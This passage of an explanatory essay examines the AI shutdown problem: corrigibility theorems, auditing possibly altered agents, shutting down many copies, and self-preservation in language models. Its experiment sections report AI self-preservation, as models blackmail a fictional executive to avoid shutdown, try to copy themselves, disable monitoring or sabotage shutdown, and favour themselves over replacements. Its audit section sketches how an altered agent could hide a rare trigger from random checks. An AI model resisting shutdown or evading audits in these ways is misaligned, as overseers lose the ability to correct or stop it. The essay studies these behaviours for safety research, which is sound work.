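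The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible total score in a round. According to the 2025 proof, suitable weights can achieve this for γ up to one-third at best, and higher values require clipping the rewards, meaning that designers cut off extreme values. The conditions appear to be stricter than that. The smallest margin is at most w₄, while the required order and gaps make M greater than 4.5w₄. The margin can therefore be large enough only if

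w₄ > 9w₄γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be below 0.1. An agent with this discount factor values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now.

The limit on failures is proportional to the size of the errors but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply the errors by 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111, and a smaller γ makes the factor larger. Tětek and colleagues found similar growth for agents that choose slightly imperfect actions.

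A second part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if none of the listed failures occurs, it guarantees only that the chance of passing 0.5 within 100 rounds is at most 99.9%, which is little assurance. The limit for human benefit is even weaker, because it is useful only if the worst safe round is as valuable as the best possible one, and in that case it allows no error. The single-round theorem is therefore much stronger evidence for the design than its extension to many rounds.

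### Agents that someone may have altered

Designers could write the five terms permanently into the system, but an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the requirements.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing but run P and then disables its switch if P stops. A perfect checker for agents could then tell whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every P. Nayebi extends the result to checkers aided by a broad class of oversight methods. The theorem does not rule out verifying a particular agent, especially one built to be easy to check.

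The problem becomes easier if the auditor considers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that a randomized program can then check the agent in a reasonable time. The auditor can also learn whether the agent passed without seeing its weights or its users' data. He defines passing as having a probability of exactly zero of a violation within those steps.

This seems too strong for a check based on random trials. An altered agent could pick a random 100-digit number and disable the switch only if that number matched a secret one. A million trials would almost certainly miss the fault, although its probability is not zero. If a violation occurs in one run in 10,000, there is still about a 90% chance that 1,000 trials will miss it. The method is more convincing for violations above some minimum frequency.

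An agent can pass a 1,000-step check and then disable its off switch at step 1,001. Nayebi recommends repeating the audit. A second check starting from step 500 would cover step 1,001 if the auditor could reproduce the agent's state at step 500. Nayebi does not claim that repeated audits provide permanent certainty.

### One switch and many copies

Nayebi's longer game includes an action called "spawn", which starts a new agent. He defines it so that the new agent inherits the same five terms and weights, and he requires every descendant to obey shutdown commands. In the revised version, he also suggests including in the caution term a measure that falls if the assistant's values or weights change. These provisions address the fourth requirement, which the correction term fails to meet.

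A definition inherited word for word may refer to something different in the copy. Suppose the original definition is "preserve switch 1", and a copy of the system runs on another machine with its own switch 2. The copy will protect switch 1 and has no reason to protect switch 2. If the definition is instead "preserve my switch", each copy will protect its own switch but may disable another's.

The definition also has to say when the system counts as off. In the single-round model, the agent is either on or off, and the switch works if a shutdown command leads to "off". With 100 copies, a successful shutdown command could mean that the original stops, that each copy has a working switch, or that one command stops them all. If each copy has a separate switch that works 99% of the time, the average reliability is still 99%, but the chance of stopping all 100 is only 37%. Making more copies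 would leave the average unchanged but make a complete shutdown less likely.

An agent could create a successor without using "spawn", for example by training another model, sending its code to a contractor, or writing instructions that an outside program follows. A rule about "spawn" would cover these cases only if the designers had classified them as the same action. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method that can change any goal to meet every requirement except the fourth, with an extension for newly created agents. The extension would also depend on what counts as a new agent.

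*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request that people can make in any form. The definition is therefore not tied to one piece of hardware, so a copy on another machine could obey the same request. The paper also limits the requirement to specified circumstances, and allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. But it does not cover repairing or preserving safety measures, although somebody still has to maintain the channel through which a request reaches the agent.

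Even if a shutdown request reaches every copy, designers still have to decide what stopping involves. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent partway through constructing a building. Halting its machines at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to run for days. Designers could define success as "one authorized request brings every descendant to a safe stop", which is closer to what people need than a working button on the original computer. Checking this would require an up-to-date record of every descendant. The agent doesn't need that record for its task, so it would have no more reason to maintain it than to maintain the button.

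## Self-preservation in language models without a written definition of self

Designers may not need to write definitions for most of the components they want protected. A capable system could learn what it runs on and protect those parts because its goals depend on them. This would not cover the shutdown button, which doesn't help the system do its task, but it might cover the processor, the memory and the stored program. Researchers have begun to test the idea on language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text, by telling them that someone is about to shut down or replace them.

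### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as it can. The robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so being off is a very bad outcome according to its goal. If it can predict this, it will try to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them.

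The same reasoning applies to individual parts. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects a system to keep several copies of its data, check them for errors and store them in different places, because damage is usually local. If the records in memory unit 3 moved to another machine, such a system would protect them there and stop protecting the old board. But it would protect a part only while the part was useful. In his talk, Omohundro allows that a system might even delete portions of its own utility function if they took up a lot of storage and it never expected to use them.

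The strength of the incentive depends on what would happen after a shutdown. Suppose the robot can lower its chance of being off by r, at a cost of c wins. It gains from doing so if

r × (wins if it stays on − wins if it is off) > c.

If the robot expects 100 more wins, faces a 20% chance of a shutdown and can remove that risk by giving up five games, protection is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 wins, so the robot gives up the five games. If a copy would take its place and win 99 games, and the goal counts the copy's wins, protection is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 wins, so the robot leaves its hardware unprotected. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy is less serious when others exist, but he still expects each copy to preserve itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

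### Conditions for the argument

A goal gives a system reason to preserve itself only if the system's survival helps achieve that goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, excludes "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off because he considers them irrelevant to most real systems. Goldstein and Robinson later proposed that goal as a safety measure. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that if two AIs have the same goals, the weaker one may destroy itself to leave the stronger in control.

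The system must also be able to consider its own shutdown. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it. The program searches only over chess moves, so it cannot consider guarding its power cable. This objection is right about ordinary chess programs but weaker for a language model that can send email and run commands on a computer, because some of its available actions affect its own operation.

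A system may also have a reason to survive when only one of its goals is considered, but not when all of them are. Survival may help it win at chess but conflict with respecting what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that nobody can predict whether an agent will resist shutdown without knowing what else it values and how much.

Finally, a system with a reason to protect the parts it depends on must also know which parts those are. A language model usually receives no signal from the chips that run it, and what it can report about itself comes largely from text. Even full access to the relevant code may not be enough, since some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine broke their own ability to edit code.

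### Shutdown experiments

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) surveys tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and by Palisade Research and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI systems. Chin concludes that behaviour resembling self-preservation can arise from goals, tools and awareness of the situation, without any survival instinct.

In June 2025 Anthropic reported on tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model received an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. The experimenters had removed less harmful options. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. An instruction not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not prevent it. Claude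 attempted blackmail much more often when it treated the situation in its written reasoning as real rather than as a test. Anthropic wrote in the report, which is excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that it knew of no such case in actual use at the time.

According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that further training on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs had cut one blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that recent Claude models scored at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic's researchers still found other harmful behaviour in similar tests, such as secret tampering with code.

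Apollo's test of OpenAI's o1 model, published in December 2024, produced much lower rates. After receiving a strongly worded goal and finding messages about its replacement, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs. It tried to disable the system that monitored it in about 5% of runs, and in less than 1% without the strong wording. Apollo was testing whether the model could recognize such strategies, not how often it would use them in ordinary work.

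Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In its first trials in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. A larger study covered 13 models and counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clearer wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

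Chin instead reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, so Grok 4's response to the strongest wording remains uncertain. Both report large differences between models, which suggests that training matters more than anything all language models share.

### One decision from two sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave each model the same upgrade decision twice, once as the deployed system that might be replaced and once as the proposed replacement. The replacement always had the better average score, by up to five percentage points. They did not ask models whether they wanted to survive, because training can teach a model to deny it.

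A consistent model could favour the upgrade in both roles, or reject it in both because switching has costs. The researchers counted the remaining pattern, in which the model kept the old system when it played the old system but chose the new one when it played the new one:

self-preservation rate = number of such reversals / number of scenarios.

One study tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios and found self-preservation rates above 40% in 13 of them. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. They had little to do with general ability. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 20.3%, while its more capable successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.3%. Models in the deployed role often invented integration costs and risks, then dismissed the same costs as negligible in the other role. Most reversals between roles came when the two systems' scores were close.

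In another version, the deployed system was known to produce more insecure code than its replacement. The reversals continued in all six models tested, but the rate fell in three.

Changing the prompt also changed the rates. The table shows two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that first writes out its reasoning.

| Added to the prompt | Direct version | Reasoning version |
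|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| We will compare your answer with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The first version's rate was still 32% with a direct instruction to accept replacement. Some of the differences for the reasoning version may be noise, because its rate without any addition varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

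A model with a low rate of self-preservation may still have poor judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real model names and published test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including weaker ones. They suggest that its training may have made it too deferential. A system like this would not reliably protect its own hardware from a bad upgrade, which is what designers would want self-preservation to do.

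### Competing explanations

The maths test interrupted models during a task, so their resistance could come from a tendency to finish tasks. According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning contributes to this. Developers reward models for correct answers to maths and coding problems, which may also teach them to work around obstacles. Omohundro's robot resists shutdown because it predicts what it would lose, but a model trained this way could resist out of habit, without making any such prediction.

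The instructions may also have been ambiguous. A model that is told to solve every problem and then hears about a shutdown has to guess which matters more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this on three leading models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that resistance disappeared when they combined the strengthened request with an explanation of how to comply. It also disappeared when they justified the request by saying that the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, the second message should have increased resistance. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, so the evidence is mixed, but ambiguity probably explains much of the original result.

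A third possibility is that models imitate what people write about death and survival. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* supports this with a test in which longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained how the model could describe itself reduced it in most. The test measured only what the models wrote. Role-play may also explain part of Migliarini and colleagues' results, because their main test assigned each model a role. However, they also compared the answers with those of the same models acting as neutral judges. Answers in the replacement role mostly agreed with the judges, and in the models with the highest rates, the answers that differed were those in the deployed role. A model could still be playing the part of a threatened system, and if it had access to real email, it could do real harm while playing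 it.

Training a model on a few examples of self-preservation language can be enough to make it produce more. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that argued against shutdown. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", denied being alive biologically but explained why continued operation mattered. The researchers had another model question the trained models in 36 new scenarios, and a judge scored each conversation for self-preservation. The tendency carried over to the new scenarios and was strongest when the training answers gave the model a personal stake. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10, the model argued openly for its survival but showed no refusal or deception.

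### What a language model could count as itself

A language model's self could be its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network responds. It could also be a running instance, which is one conversation or task and its accumulated text. Other candidates are the persona, which is the character that training and instructions produce, and the line of successors, which is the series of models that a developer releases under one name.

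Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of the same model, and instance 7 is halfway through sorting a customer's accounts. A technician deletes instance 7 and its records. The weights are still on the server and the other 999 instances keep running, but the half-finished work is gone. The table compares this deletion with two other changes.

| Change | Weights | Instance 7 | Persona | Line of successors |
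|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician deletes instance 7 | Unharmed | Destroyed | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| Company deletes the weights after training a successor with the same character | Destroyed | Ends, unless the successor receives its records | Continues | Continues |
| Company gives the same weights a new character in later conversations | Unharmed | Unharmed | Replaced | Continues |

A system that protected its weights would not resist the first change, while one that protected its current instance would. Philosophers' standards for whether the Ship of Theseus remains the same ship lead to similar disagreements, but an AI system, unlike a ship, can have a thousand copies at the same time.

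The experiments threatened different things that a model might count as itself. Palisade's shutdown ended one run and left the model's weights untouched, so a model that identified with its weights would have had nothing to defend. This is another reason to suspect that the models were protecting the task. The training answers in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* listed three losses that a backup of the weights would not prevent: accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work.

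There is some evidence that models treat a successor in their own line as a continuation. Qwen3-30B's rates fell when the prompt called the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one. In the test with real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude had stronger scores. Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether this came from knowledge of product families or from deliberate training.

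The post *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* took six descriptions of what a model is, including its weights, an instance and a lineage, and wrote a self-contradictory version of each. It then repeated an earlier identity experiment on twelve mixed sets of these descriptions and found that a self-description can persist even when it doesn't make sense.

Self-preservation is an unreliable substitute for a written definition of self, because one added sentence about the successor can change how strongly a model defends the deployed system. Designers may then have no record of what the model was protecting before. A fixed definition at least keeps the same wording, even as its meaning shifts.

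### An AI that declines to improve itself

An AI has a reason not to build a successor that might not share its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a successor could threaten the AI that built it, just as advanced AI could threaten humans. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system begins dismantling the hardware the first AI runs on, and destroys that AI when it tries to intervene.

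Copying the goal may not help. Suppose the first AI gets credit only for paper clips it makes itself, and it gives its successor a goal with the same wording. The successor then gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel. Salib's example depends on what "itself" covers, and this conflict would disappear if the goal counted clips made by any successor. Salib also considers having both systems maximize a single shared score, but he argues that AIs would face mostly the same difficulties in aligning a successor as people do.

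According to Salib, whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor. An AI that can improve itself before it recognizes the danger may do so recklessly, while one that has already solved alignment can improve safely. Salib expects most AIs to find alignment hard and to recognize the danger first, since people of ordinary intelligence already do. He therefore predicts that progress will pause around human level, at least if AIs get to decide. Competition could still force each AI to improve for fear of the others, but he cites game theory research suggesting that AIs could cooperate to prevent this more easily than people can.

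Omohundro also expects AIs to be careful about changing themselves, because a small error in the goal could do damage for as long as the system exists. But he expects them to make changes after studying themselves closely, and thinks it is hopeless to try to stop them with barriers around their code. The theorem about realistic agents supports part of his view, but it assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do, while Salib's argument is about agents that don't know this.

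An AI could also decide to build a successor despite the risk that it wouldn't share the AI's goal. Suppose the AI expects to make 100 tonnes of paper clips by itself, while a successor would make 300 tonnes if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor makes more paper clips on average if the chance of a shared goal exceeds one in three. If the successor could make 10,000 tonnes, a chance of just over 1% would be enough, because the AI can never lose more than its 100 tonnes. An AI that only wanted 100 tonnes would have no reason to take the risk. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for AIs with modest goals than for the paper-clip maximizer he uses to illustrate it.

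An AI that refused to improve itself might still change. Salib accepts that people could build much more capable systems without AI help. Designers would then have to check whether a definition written for the old system still protected the right parts of the new one.
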